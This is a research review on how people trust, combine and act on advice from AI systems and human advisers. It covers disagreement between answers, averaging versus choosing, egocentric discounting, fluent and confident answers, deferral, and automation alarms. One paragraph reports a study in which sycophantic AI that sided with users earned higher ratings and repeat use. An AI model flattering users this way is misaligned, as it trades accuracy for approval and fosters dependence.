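Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, showed people ten GPT-4 responses to the same prompt. Each of the 19 participants, nearly all graduate students, considered one of four questions and saw a single response, ten responses, and another ten with colours marking similar wording. There were no statistically significant differences in trust, workload or how human the AI seemed, which is unsurprising with so few people.

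The interviews are more informative. Several participants compared the responses and treated consistency as a sign of accuracy. One said that frequent disagreement would lower their trust in the system, but also thought that varied responses made the model look knowledgeable because they contained more facts, "whether some of the facts are true or not".

One of the four questions, a logic puzzle, shows what a reader could gain from disagreement. Keira and Clarissa each have a brother, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. Who has an elder brother? The answer is Clarissa, because her brother must be older. Of the ten plain responses that the paper reproduces, eight begin by naming Keira and two by naming Clarissa.

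A reader who counted these opening answers would choose Keira with some confidence, but could find the mistake in under a minute by noticing the two exceptions and following their reasoning. Several of the responses that open with Keira even include the fact that her brother must be younger than she is, which rules her out. The disagreement is useful here because it gives the reader a reason to check an answer that she is able to check.

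### Does disagreement reveal errors or only lower trust?

Lu's and Lee's experiments can be compared directly on how often people followed right and wrong advice. The film-review percentages below are the statistical models' estimates for a typical participant who saw second opinions from the set that usually agreed with the main AI. Lee's percentages cover only people who started with a different answer, so the changes within each experiment matter more than the overall levels.

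| Experiment | What people saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, first experiment | AI alone | 87% | 79% |
| | A peer disagreed | 67% | 55% |
| Film reviews, second experiment | AI alone | 85% | 75% |
| | "Another AI" disagreed | 77% | 66% |
| Nobel laureates | Three passages agreed | 92% | 89% |
| | Two against one | 71% | 69% |

If disagreement helped people find errors, it would widen the gap between the last two columns. The gap grows from 8 points to 12 in the first experiment and hardly changes in the other two. In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, split panels made people more reluctant to switch to the majority's answer, whether the majority was right or wrong. Mishra and colleagues found that conflict between an AI's component verdicts barely changed people's decisions. In their review of earlier work, they conclude that people seem to treat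 visible disagreement as a general cue about trust rather than as evidence about the particular case.

In earlier studies, disagreement tended to come with worse advice, so some loss of trust was justified. But it is a mistake to become as wary of a good adviser as of a bad one just because the two disagree.

The main counterexample concerns contradictions within a single answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional language model. Explanations generally made people rely more on the answers, whether right or wrong. But three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people relied less on these answers than on wrong answers with a consistent explanation or with none.

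This may be because a contradiction within an explanation shows the reader where to look, while a bare "negative" beside another adviser's "positive" doesn't. However, the contradictions arose naturally in the generated text, so the three questions that contained them may have differed from the rest in other ways. The comparison also covers only wrong answers, and people might have been just as suspicious of a right answer with a muddled explanation.

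*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports a less encouraging result from a further experiment with a model called Theta. The consistency of Theta's explanations reliably affected secondary measures of reliance, such as how highly people rated its justifications, but not how often they answered correctly.

None of these experiments gave people conflicting answers from two real, named language models, or from two clinical AI systems reading the same scan. Such experiments appear to be rare, although people can now easily put the same question to several chatbots. *LLMartini* (2025) comes close, describing an interface that merges different models' responses where they are similar and puts them side by side where they diverge. In a test with 18 people, the interface made tasks more efficient and users more satisfied than switching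 between browser tabs did. Neither result measures whether users were better at spotting which model was wrong.

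## Do people choose one answer when they should average, or average when they should choose?

When two AI systems disagree about a number, a person can choose one estimate or average the two, whereas on a yes-or-no question she has to pick a side. Research on human advisers suggests that people choose one estimate too often, particularly when one of the estimates is their own. Researchers have repeated only parts of that work with AI.

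### Two worked examples

Suppose the true value is 130, and two advisers estimate 100 and 140. They miss by 30 and 10. The average, 120, misses by 10, the same as the better estimate. Someone who picked an adviser by tossing a coin would miss by 20 on average.

Now suppose the estimates are 60 and 128, which miss by 70 and 2. The average, 94, misses by 36. Picking one at random would also miss by 36 on average, so anyone who can pick the better estimate more than half the time should choose instead of averaging.

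The first pair brackets the truth, with one estimate too low and the other too high, so the errors partly cancel. Both estimates in the second pair are too low, so nothing cancels. Larrick and Soll (2006) coined the term "bracketing" in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* and pointed out that if two judges' estimates ever bracket the truth, averaging must beat the average judge over the long run. This is because averaging does better than picking one judge at random when the estimates bracket the truth, and exactly as well when they don't.

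### When choosing beats averaging

Jack Soll and Richard Larrick extended this work in 2009 with a model of when averaging is more accurate than choosing one estimate. The answer depends on how often the estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth, how much the advisers differ in accuracy, and how well the person can identify the more accurate adviser.

A simple version follows from the examples. Compared with a coin toss, averaging saves the smaller of the two errors whenever the estimates bracket the truth (10 in the first example) and saves nothing otherwise. Choosing saves more the further apart the errors are and the better the person is at picking. If p is her chance of picking the better estimate, she should choose when:

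(p − ½) × average gap between the two errors > bracketing rate × average smaller error when they bracket

If one adviser always misses by 10 and the other by 30, and their estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth 30% of the time, averaging reduces the expected error by 0.3 × 10 = 3 compared with picking an adviser at random. Choosing reduces it by 20 × (p − ½), where p is the probability of picking the better adviser, so a person needs to pick the better adviser more than 65% of the time for choosing to be more accurate. If the errors are 10 and 15 instead, choosing can reduce the expected error by at most 2.5, so averaging is more accurate than even always picking the better adviser.

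In *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, Soll explains that bracketing requires advisers who approach a question differently, with different information and training. AI systems that share errors bracket the truth less often. The table assumes that the two advisers are equally accurate, have no shared bias, and make errors that follow a bell curve. Its two higher correlations, 0.59 between different models and 0.91 between two answers from one model, come from the small language models described earlier.

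| Error correlation | How often the estimates bracket the truth | Average's typical miss, compared with one estimate's | Success rate at which choosing matches averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 29% smaller | 85% |
| 0.59 | 30% | 11% smaller | 66% |
| 0.91 | 14% | 2% smaller | 56% |

Choosing between related models therefore takes less skill to pay off. But a track record can't supply that skill here, because the advisers are equally accurate overall, and the user has to judge each answer on its merits. (The last column also assumes that she picks equally well whether the two errors are close or far apart. Someone who mainly spots gross errors could manage with a lower success rate.)

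### Why people undervalue averaging

In three experiments, Larrick and Soll had participants reason about averaging from summary data, from specific instances or in the abstract. Many wrongly believed that averaging two people's estimates is no more accurate than picking one at random. The mistake was less common when the two estimates fell on opposite sides of the truth more often, or when it was easier to see that they did. In a fourth experiment, Larrick and Soll traced the mistake partly to faulty rules of inference. They add that people may have few opportunities to learn how much averaging would have helped them.

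Soll and Larrick's 2009 paper examined how people revise an estimate after seeing someone else's. Participants tended either to choose one of the two estimates or to average them, and they favoured choosing. Most would have been more accurate if they had always averaged.

A mean weight of advice can hide how often people choose one answer instead of averaging. In *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), 30 students estimated the dates of 15 historical events, saw another student's estimate for each and then answered again, with a bonus for accuracy. The mean weight of advice was 0.27, so on average they moved about a quarter of the way towards the advice. The weight was between 0.4 and 0.6, close to equal weighting, on only 20% of trials. It was higher on 22%, where students mostly or wholly adopted the advice, and lower on 58%. For the overall mean to be 0.27, the low group must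 have averaged about 0.1 or less, so students barely moved on most trials.

Yaniv asked participants, among other questions, when the Suez Canal opened. It opened in 1869. In his sample display, the participant's first estimate is 1905, which is 36 years too late, and the adviser's is 1830, which is 39 years too early. The average of the two is off by a year and a half. Giving the adviser's estimate a weight of 0.27 would produce 1885, which is off by 16 years.

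The same caution applies to the forecasting experiment with an "enterprise" and a "personal" AI, where the two systems and the participant's own forecast received broadly similar weights. People could have produced those weights by averaging all three forecasts or by adopting a different one each time.

### Overweighting one's own estimate

Egocentric discounting means giving advice too little weight because it competes with one's own opinion. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) measured it in three studies in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*. They also found that people quickly form an impression of an adviser, and that an adviser may lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. A 2023 meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, cited in *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025), put the mean weight of advice at 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42).

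That weight is too low when adviser and judge are equally accurate. In Yaniv's experiment, the advisers were slightly more accurate than the participants, with an average error of 50 years compared with 56. He calculated in hindsight that the best weight for the advice would have averaged 0.44. Yaniv argues that people give advice too little weight because they know the reasons behind their own estimate but not those behind the adviser's. This fits his finding that participants with more accurate first estimates, who presumably had more reasons to draw on, gave advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the others.

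People are better at combining two estimates from others than at combining someone else's estimate with their own. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011), Soll and Mannes gave participants identical feedback about the accuracy of past judgments. Participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate, but averaged when combining two estimates from others. Soll and Mannes concluded that neither privileged access to one's own reasons nor an inflated view of one's own ability adequately explains the difference. According to the review in *Context of advice*, people combining others' estimates can also adjust for differences in the advisers' ability.

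In Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), participants estimated the calories in foods with the help of other people's estimates. Some did not know which food they were judging, so they could not form their own opinion first. These "blindfolded" participants were more accurate than those who could, though less confident. Someone who asks three chatbots about a subject she knows nothing about may therefore combine their estimates quite well. The result also means that making people answer first, which can protect them from a wrong recommendation, can make them less accurate when the answer is a number.

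Egocentric discounting matters little among equals. Adding 0.17 to the weight of advice on every trial would have reduced the errors in Yaniv's experiment by only another 3% to 6%. Most of the gain in accuracy came from considering a second estimate at all.

Giving advice too little weight does more harm when the adviser is much better than the person, as an AI may be. Suppose a user typically misses by 20 and an AI by 10, with independent errors and no bias. If she gives the AI's answer a weight of 0.39, her final estimate typically misses by 12.8, which is worse than copying the AI. The best weight is 0.8, which reduces the typical miss to 8.9. If the AI also missed by 20, a weight of 0.39 would lead to a typical miss of 14.5, only slightly worse than the 14.1 from a plain average.

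Evidence on AI is mixed. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists underweighted the AI, which looks like the same habit. But in the forecasting experiment with two AI advisers, participants gave their own forecast about a third of the weight, as if they had averaged all three forecasts. In *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments* (Yaniv and Milyavsky, 2007), participants who received two pieces of advice attributed to people gave their own estimate a weight of 0.71. The two experiments used different tasks and calculated the weights differently, so the contrast only weakly suggests that people are less egocentric with AI.

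### Preferring advisers who agree

A person with several estimates can also favour those closest to her own. Yaniv and Milyavsky tested this in another experiment, with 170 students and 24 questions about historical dates. Each student saw two, four or eight estimates drawn at random from other students' answers. The researchers compared the students' final estimates with the results of several simple rules.

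With four or eight estimates, the rules that best matched the students' behaviour dropped the one or two estimates furthest from the student's own and averaged the rest. Yaniv and Milyavsky call this egocentric trimming. With two estimates, the median of those two and the student's own fitted best, but egocentric trimming was not reliably worse. Students kept their first estimate unchanged in 38% to 40% of cases, although it was exactly right less than 5% of the time.

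The advice still reduced the average error by 27% with two estimates, 28% with four and 33% with eight. But in every group, the median of the advice and the student's own estimate was more accurate than the student's final estimate.

An invented example shows why. The truth is again 130, a user's estimate is 90, and four advisers answer 100, 125, 135 and 150.

| Method | Result | Misses by |
|---|---|---|
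| Drop the two furthest from her own, average the rest | 105 | 25 |
| Average all five | 120 | 10 |
| Drop the highest and lowest, average the rest | 120 | 10 |
| Take the median | 125 | 5 |

The third method discards the user's own estimate, which is the lowest of the five. Egocentric trimming always keeps her estimate, however far it is from the others.

The median also protects against the opposite mistake of averaging in an estimate that deserves no weight. If three chatbots estimate a quantity at 100, 140 and 130,000, and the third estimate is wrong because of a unit error, the mean is over 43,000 but the median is 140.

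Some suspicion of distant advice is reasonable, since advice far from a well-informed person's own estimate is more likely to be wrong. In Yaniv's second study, the more knowledgeable half of the participants gave near advice a weight of 0.33 and far advice 0.17. The less knowledgeable half showed no such decline (0.44 and 0.49), perhaps because they felt they could learn even from distant advice. But *Seeking Advice* reports that people who could request as many estimates as they liked gave distant advice more weight than close advice. That is encouraging for users of chatbots, who can easily get another answer.

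*Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2009) argues that people undervalue independent opinions that conflict, yet trust a consensus that arises only because the opinions were not independent. They can therefore be more confident in their less accurate judgments. A user who keeps asking chatbots until two of them agree with her can create such a consensus herself.

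Some evidence also suggests that people prefer AI systems that agree with them. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025), participants discussed personal conflicts with an AI or read its responses. They rated the responses higher in quality when the AI took their side, and were more willing to use that AI again. Because these conflicts had no agreed right answer, the experiments can't measure how much accuracy people lose by preferring agreement.

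### Averaging a few of the best advisers

Averaging everyone gives the worst adviser as much influence as the best, while choosing one adviser loses the benefit of errors cancelling out. As a middle course, Albert Mannes, Soll and Larrick proposed in *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014) ranking advisers by some sign of ability, such as accuracy on recent questions, and averaging the top few. In simulations and 90 existing datasets, the average of the top five was very accurate across a wide range of conditions. Huang, Broomell and Golman, in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, describe the method as giving equal weight to the best judges and none to the rest.

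Suppose five unbiased advisers make independent errors, and three typically miss by 10 while two typically miss by 30. The average of all five typically misses by 9.2, barely better than one good adviser, while the average of the best three misses by 5.8. If all five typically missed by 10, dropping two would raise the typical miss of the average only from 4.5 to 5.8. Averaging the three that seem best is therefore fairly safe even when the ranking is uncertain.

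Mannes and his colleagues found that people are drawn to experts and dislike plain crowd averages, but are willing to use a select few.

Ranking AI systems by accuracy alone may put three near copies at the top. Budescu and Chen, in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, instead measured each person's contribution, meaning their performance relative to the group. They used this measure to weight the forecasts of 1,233 people on almost 200 current events, and it beat both equal weights and weights based on absolute accuracy. The measure seems well suited to language models, since an accurate model that repeats another's errors adds little. But the forecasters were human, and someone using three chatbots can't rank them without a record of their past answers.

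### Preferring long, fluent and confident answers

Chatbots usually supply prose along with any number, and people can choose between answers based on how the text reads. Some of the participants who read conflicting passages about Nobel laureates picked the passage that seemed more fluent or logical.

The largest body of evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous AI systems side by side and vote for one. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang added the length and formatting of the answers to the statistical model that ranks the systems. Longer answers won more votes, and length affected the votes far more than headings, lists or bold type did. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

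This doesn't prove that voters were fooled, because a longer answer may contain more of what they wanted, and a vote records which answer someone preferred, whether or not it was correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) instead asked people how likely an AI's answer was to be correct. Longer explanations raised people's confidence but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

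A confident tone has a similar effect. In *Human Feedback is Not Gold Standard*, Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo (2024) instructed language models to write more or less assertively and asked people to look for errors in the results. People noticed fewer factual errors in assertive text than its quality warranted.

Samia Kabir and colleagues (2024), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions. Twelve programmers then compared some of these answers with answers written by people. They preferred ChatGPT's answers 35% of the time, often because they were comprehensive and well phrased, and overlooked the misinformation in them 39% of the time. Very few people took part and the model dates from 2023, so neither error rate describes current systems.

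Fluent writing is a poor guide to which of two language models is right, because both can write fluently when they are wrong. It can be a useful cue when judging people, who often write more clearly about what they understand.

### Answers that have no midpoint

Larrick and Soll's result holds when the penalty for error is convex, meaning that the penalty for the midpoint of two estimates is never larger than the average of their two penalties. The size of the error is one such penalty. But suppose a machine part works only if its length is within 5 of the true value of 130. If the estimates are 60 and 128, choosing one by coin toss gives a working part half the time, while using their average, 94, never does.

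Diagnoses often can't sensibly be averaged. Suppose one AI system diagnoses a bacterial infection and recommends antibiotics, while another diagnoses an autoimmune disease and recommends drugs that suppress the immune system. Giving half a dose of each could undertreat an infection and weaken the patient's defences against it. But a doctor can average the probabilities behind the diagnoses. If the systems estimate the chance of infection at 80% and 40%, she can start from 60% and choose the treatment or further test that makes most sense at those odds.

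Mixing plans fails for a different reason, which is that the parts of a plan depend on one another. One chatbot might advise a shop to charge a low price and order a lot of stock, and another to charge a high price and order little. Either plan could work, but if the shop combined the low price with the small order, it would sell out at once, and if it combined the high price with the large order, its shelves would stay full.

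Code blended from two programs can run and still give wrong results. If one program measures time in seconds and the other in milliseconds, a user who copies a function from each may get results that are wrong by a factor of a thousand. She is safer choosing one complete program and using the other to test it, for example by running both on the same inputs and investigating any difference. There is little direct evidence on how often people combine AI answers in harmful ways like this, because most experiments on combining advice have used single numbers or yes-or-no questions.

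## Do several answers make people hesitate or avoid deciding?

When AI systems give conflicting answers, a person can choose one, average them, or hold back. Holding back covers four different outcomes that people often lump together as "paralysis".

- Longer decision time means that she takes longer but still answers.
- Lower confidence means that she answers, perhaps just as quickly, but is less sure that she is right.
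- Deferral means that she puts the decision off so that she can wait, think or look for more information. Asking yet another chatbot is a form of deferral.
- No decision means that she never answers, either because she declines to or because she lets the deadline pass.

These outcomes don't always occur together. In the film-review experiments, people took longer when second opinions often contradicted the AI, but they were no less confident. *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral* reports five studies in which time pressure made shoppers less likely to defer a choice when the options conflicted strongly. People may therefore decide quickly more because of a deadline than because the choice is easy.

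### When not answering is the right response

Deferral is justified when waiting or declining is worth more than giving the best available answer, and unjustified when it costs more than it could gain. If declining costs nothing and brings nothing, a person should answer only when:

Chance of being right > loss from a wrong answer ÷ (gain from a right answer + loss from a wrong answer)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, a person should answer whenever she is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm, she needs to be more than 75% likely to be right.

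In the earlier panel of three independent advisers, a 2–1 majority is right 70% of the time and a unanimous vote 93%. If a wrong answer loses three times as much as a right one gains, acting is worthwhile only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right. The person deciding should therefore act on the unanimous vote but not on the split one, even though the majority is probably right in both cases. If the advisers share errors, as in the crude model with a correlation of 0.4, a unanimous vote is right only 78% of the time, which is barely enough to justify acting.

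Waiting can also bring new evidence, such as a test result, which makes deferral more attractive. But *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* reports seven experiments in which people put off important decisions more than unimportant ones, even when deferring cost money and had no material benefit. Importance had this effect whether or not the options conflicted, but not when one option was clearly better than the rest. Someone who keeps putting off a medical decision after consulting three chatbots may therefore be reacting more to the seriousness of the question than to any disagreement between the answers.

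### Conflict between options

In classical decision theory, a person assigns each option a value and chooses the one with the highest, so adding an option can't make someone who would have bought something leave with nothing. In *Choice under Conflict*, Tversky and Shafir (1992) argued that people violate this rule. For example, a shopper might buy the only discounted camera in a shop, but go home to think about it if the shop also had a better, more expensive one. In several studies, Tversky and Shafir found that adding options to a set or improving them could make people more likely to defer, search for alternatives or accept a default.

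They attributed this to the conflict that arises when each option is better in some respect and the person has to make a trade-off. There is no such conflict when one option is better in every way. Dhar (1997) similarly found that people put off choosing more often when options were close in attractiveness. The effect shrank when participants first practised putting a monetary value on the trade-offs.

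However, the effect may not be robust. *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* reports 40 replications of this line of research, some direct and some with altered designs, involving 26,703 people in total. They cast doubt on whether the earlier results replicate. Conflict may still cause deferral in some circumstances, but the earlier finding about choosing between two cameras is not enough reason to assume that two conflicting AI answers will make a user put off a decision.

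Conflict between AI answers also differs from conflict between products. A shopper may struggle to choose between two good cameras because she doesn't know what she wants, even though both could be worth buying. When two AI systems disagree about a fact, their disagreement is evidence about the quality of the advice, so it may be sensible to put off deciding.

### Choice overload

Choice overload is the idea that too many options make people less willing to choose, or less satisfied with their choice. The best-known evidence is an experiment published in 2000 by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, who set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery shop. There, 30% of the customers who saw six jams later bought one with a coupon, compared with 3% of those who saw 24.

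*Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect of a larger assortment was almost zero, but results varied considerably between experiments. Scheibehenne had also tried to reproduce the jam result in a German supermarket and found no overload.

Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, found a significant overall effect once they accounted for the circumstances of each choice. Overload depended on how complex the options were, how difficult the task was, how uncertain people were about their preferences, and whether they were trying to choose or just browsing. This is compatible with the near-zero average that Scheibehenne and colleagues found, since such an average can combine harm in some situations with benefits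 in others. Scheibehenne and colleagues also describe studies in which people with clear preferences were more likely to choose from a larger assortment.

Neither review provides much evidence about people comparing a few chatbots. In the experiments that Scheibehenne and colleagues combined, the "small" assortments averaged seven options and the large ones 34, so three AI answers would be fewer than most of the small assortments contained. Three long answers on an unfamiliar subject could still be hard to compare, which is one of the conditions that Chernev and colleagues identified, but the difficulty would come more from their content than their number.

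Chernev and colleagues also concluded that satisfaction or confidence, regret, deferral and willingness to switch are interchangeable measures of overload. That may be true of shopping, but it is risky to assume for AI advice, which can change people's confidence without changing their decision.

### One AI adviser and "I don't know"

The clearest evidence suggests that AI advice makes people less likely to decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, and could leave any of them unanswered. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always get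 them wrong.

In the first experiment, participants without AI left 36% of the questions unanswered. Those who could consult the AI left 6% unanswered. In a replication with prerecorded AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. (Blank responses, admissions of ignorance and random typing all counted as unanswered, but hesitant guesses did not.)

The next three experiments also varied the stakes. Some participants earned $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically instead of on request.

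| Experiment | Pay for accuracy | Unanswered, without AI | Unanswered, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (automatic) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 (automatic) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the three groups without pay, access to the AI reduced the share of right answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. In experiment 3, unpaid participants without AI left an average of 1.9 of the six questions unanswered, got 1.7 right and got 2.4 wrong. Those with AI left 0.1 unanswered, got 0.6 right and got 5.3 wrong. Of the 2.8 extra errors, about 1.0 replaced a right answer and 1.8 replaced an "I don't know", which a measure based only on right answers would have missed.

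Only experiment 2 measured confidence. Without pay, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 among people without AI and 75.9 among people with it. Asking about confidence may have encouraged people to guess, which could explain why relatively few questions went unanswered in that experiment.

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that pay would make people decline more often, and that access to AI would weaken this effect. The prediction about AI failed in all three experiments. Pay made no reliable difference to declining in experiment 2. In experiment 3, which reminded participants of the stakes before every question, pay increased declining by 9 percentage points without AI and 6 with it. In experiment 4, only the 6-point increase among people with AI was reliable.

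In experiment 3, pay also made people consult the AI less often, on an average of 4.5 of the six questions compared with 5.3 without pay. Pay improved their accuracy, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI.

Under the payment rule, someone who left every question blank would have broken even. Based on the published averages, paid participants would have lost 3 to 7 cents over the six questions without AI and 36 to 39 cents with it. Even people without AI therefore answered slightly too often. People with AI answered more often still, and in most of those extra cases declining would have been justified.

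### What the choice of questions implies

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the drop in unanswered questions can't reflect sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because this tool was unreliable. That is true judged by the outcome, but participants didn't know how the researchers had chosen the questions and, like Shaw and Nave's participants, had good reason to expect right answers. If this AI had been right 90% of the time, the same drop would have been a large gain.

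The experiments show that people stop declining to answer when an AI offers an answer, even on questions they should decline. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test an AI that is usually right, so the experiments don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same questions, all three failed on the one about Monica's vehicle but were often right on the others.

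The AI was also occasionally right. Its 18 prerecorded answers include a green turtle, which the marking key accepts, and a team in white with blue trim, for which "white" would have earned a mark. Someone who copied every answer would have scored 6% to 11% on average, depending on how fully she copied the team answer. Unpaid participants with AI scored 7% to 11%, so their results look much like those of people who copied nearly everything.

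### Confidence after contradictory advice

Someone who has already committed to an answer may react differently. Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld studied this in an experiment with 440 people, published in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) is a press account of the experiment. After a short conversation with another player, each participant predicted how much money that player had given them and rated their confidence. They then saw an estimate, supposedly from an AI, that the researchers had set above or below the participant's own, and made a final prediction.

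Participants' confidence fell after the advice, and it fell more among those who rejected the advice and kept their answer. A measure of switching alone would not detect this drop.

The study had no group without advice, so part of the fall may have come from rating the same judgement twice. The difference between those who accepted the advice and those who rejected it is also what one would expect from sensible people, because the AI's estimate supports the judgement of a person who adopts it and still counts against the judgement of a person who doesn't. The researchers had scripted the estimate, so it contained no real information, but participants had no way to know that.

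Some participants were good at judging when to stick to their own answer. Among those whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48% of people with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of people with high confidence. The difference was smaller among participants whose confidence didn't match their accuracy well.

AI advice raised confidence in the film experiment but seems to have lowered it in the money-sharing experiment. *The Effect of AI Advice on Human Confidence in Decision-Making* reports a result closer to the first. In an image-classification task with 458 people, AI advice could increase overconfidence, though less so when participants also saw how certain the AI was. The film and money-sharing results may differ because many people had no answer of their own to the film questions, so the AI supplied one, whereas everyone in the money-sharing experiment had to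 commit to an answer before seeing AI advice that contradicted it.

### Would conflicting AI advisers restore doubt?

There is little direct evidence on whether seeing several answers makes people hesitate or avoid deciding. In the experiments on panels, second opinions and component verdicts, participants had to choose between two answers. Tsuchiya and Baba thought that 3–2 votes confused people, for example, but their participants still had to pick a side. Marcoccia and colleagues let people decline but gave them only one AI. In an article about their research, IBM notes that the research offers no evidence on whether competing answers would reduce misplaced confidence.

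*The confidence equation*, a summary of related research from the Journal of Management Studies, reports that people lost confidence and went back to their intuition when other data contradicted an AI's advice. If conflicting chatbots have the same effect, users might become as willing to say "I don't know" as people without AI, or they might equally go back to a confident guess.

The film questions would suit a proper test of whether conflicting answers make people decline to answer, because the AI's prerecorded answers contradict one another on all six. For example, the animal on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix* is a boar in one answer, a crocodile in another and a wolf in the third. Participants who consulted the AI saw only one of the three, chosen at random. The test would show some people all three at once. It would also need questions on which most of the AI's answers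 are right, because people might decline those too, and the display could then prevent more right answers than errors.

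## What changes when one operator supervises several automated systems at once?

In the experiments so far, the AI systems answered the same question, so people could compare their answers. An operator can't do that when her systems do separate jobs, such as monitoring an engine and navigating. For each system, she has to decide whether to believe it when it raises an alarm and whether to leave it alone when it doesn't.

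### Compliance and reliance

Researchers who study alarms distinguish compliance, which means acting when an automated aid raises an alarm, from reliance, which means not acting when it raises none. This sense of reliance is narrower than the usual sense of relying on AI advice. Too much compliance leads to commission errors, and too much reliance leads to omission errors.

The aid can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real problem. Rice and Hunt, in *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation*, summarise earlier research in which false alarms tended to reduce compliance and misses tended to reduce reliance. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* describes a proposed explanation, which is that people form one kind of trust in an aid's signals and another in its silence.

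Compliance and reliance are not fully independent, however. Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens had applied the distinction to simulated drone flights. In 2007, they and Jason McCarley tested it with 32 students who tracked a target while an aid helped them monitor a system. The aid's misses seemed to reduce only reliance, but its false alarms reduced both. One plausible reason is that operators who no longer believe the alarms start watching the gauges themselves, and then stop relying on the aid's silence too.

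Ignoring alarms can also be reasonable. Suppose a monitor takes 10,000 readings, 100 of which come from a real fault. It detects 95% of the faulty readings and raises a false alarm on 5% of the healthy ones. That gives 95 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only 16% of its alarms are real, while 99.9% of the readings that raise no alarm are healthy. An engineer could make the monitor less sensitive to reduce false alarms, but it would miss more faults.

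### When one system fails, do people lose trust in all of them?

After seeing one aid fail, an operator with component-specific trust loses trust only in that aid, while an operator with system-wide trust also loses some trust in the others.

In early experiments by John Lee and Neville Moray, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, one of which sometimes failed. Their trust in one subsystem could change without affecting their trust in the others.

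Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, found instead that participants combined their experience of two automated aids into one overall impression of reliability, rather than judging each aid separately. The 36 participants simulated a drone flight, in which they tracked a moving target and monitored two gauges, each with its own aid. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) reports that the aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, depending on the condition.

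With two gauges, the faulty aid was half of the system, so later experiments added more gauges. Stephen Rice and Kasha Geels used four and found the same pattern. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark used eight in *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (2013). In the faulty conditions, one aid was 70% reliable and produced either false alarms or misses, while the other seven were perfect. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) describes the same design. Both kinds of error reduced people's compliance with and reliance on the perfect aids, and false alarms had a larger effect than misses.

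A single overall impression can also make people trust the faulty aid too much. If one of eight aids is 70% reliable and the others are perfect, their average reliability is 96%. An operator who applied that average to every aid would trust the seven perfect aids slightly too little and the faulty one far too much. Real operators probably do something between this and judging each aid separately.

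When one system makes an error, it is sensible to trust the others somewhat less if they have something in common with it, such as a sensor, a supplier or a maintenance crew. If two agents are copies of one language model, a mistake by one is good evidence that the other would make it too. In the gauge experiments, by contrast, participants could learn from experience that the other aids were reliable.

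Rice and colleagues ran two surveys about imagined failures, one with 94 people and one with 120. Some participants in the first imagined a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, and some in the second imagined a rental car with a faulty low-fuel warning light. Both groups reported less trust in the vehicle's automated devices than people who imagined a trip without the failure. These results are hard to interpret because participants didn't know how reliable the other devices were, and a faulty fuel light might reasonably make a driver wonder about the brakes. The main statistical tests also average the failed device with the other four, so they don't establish how much of the drop in trust spread to those four.

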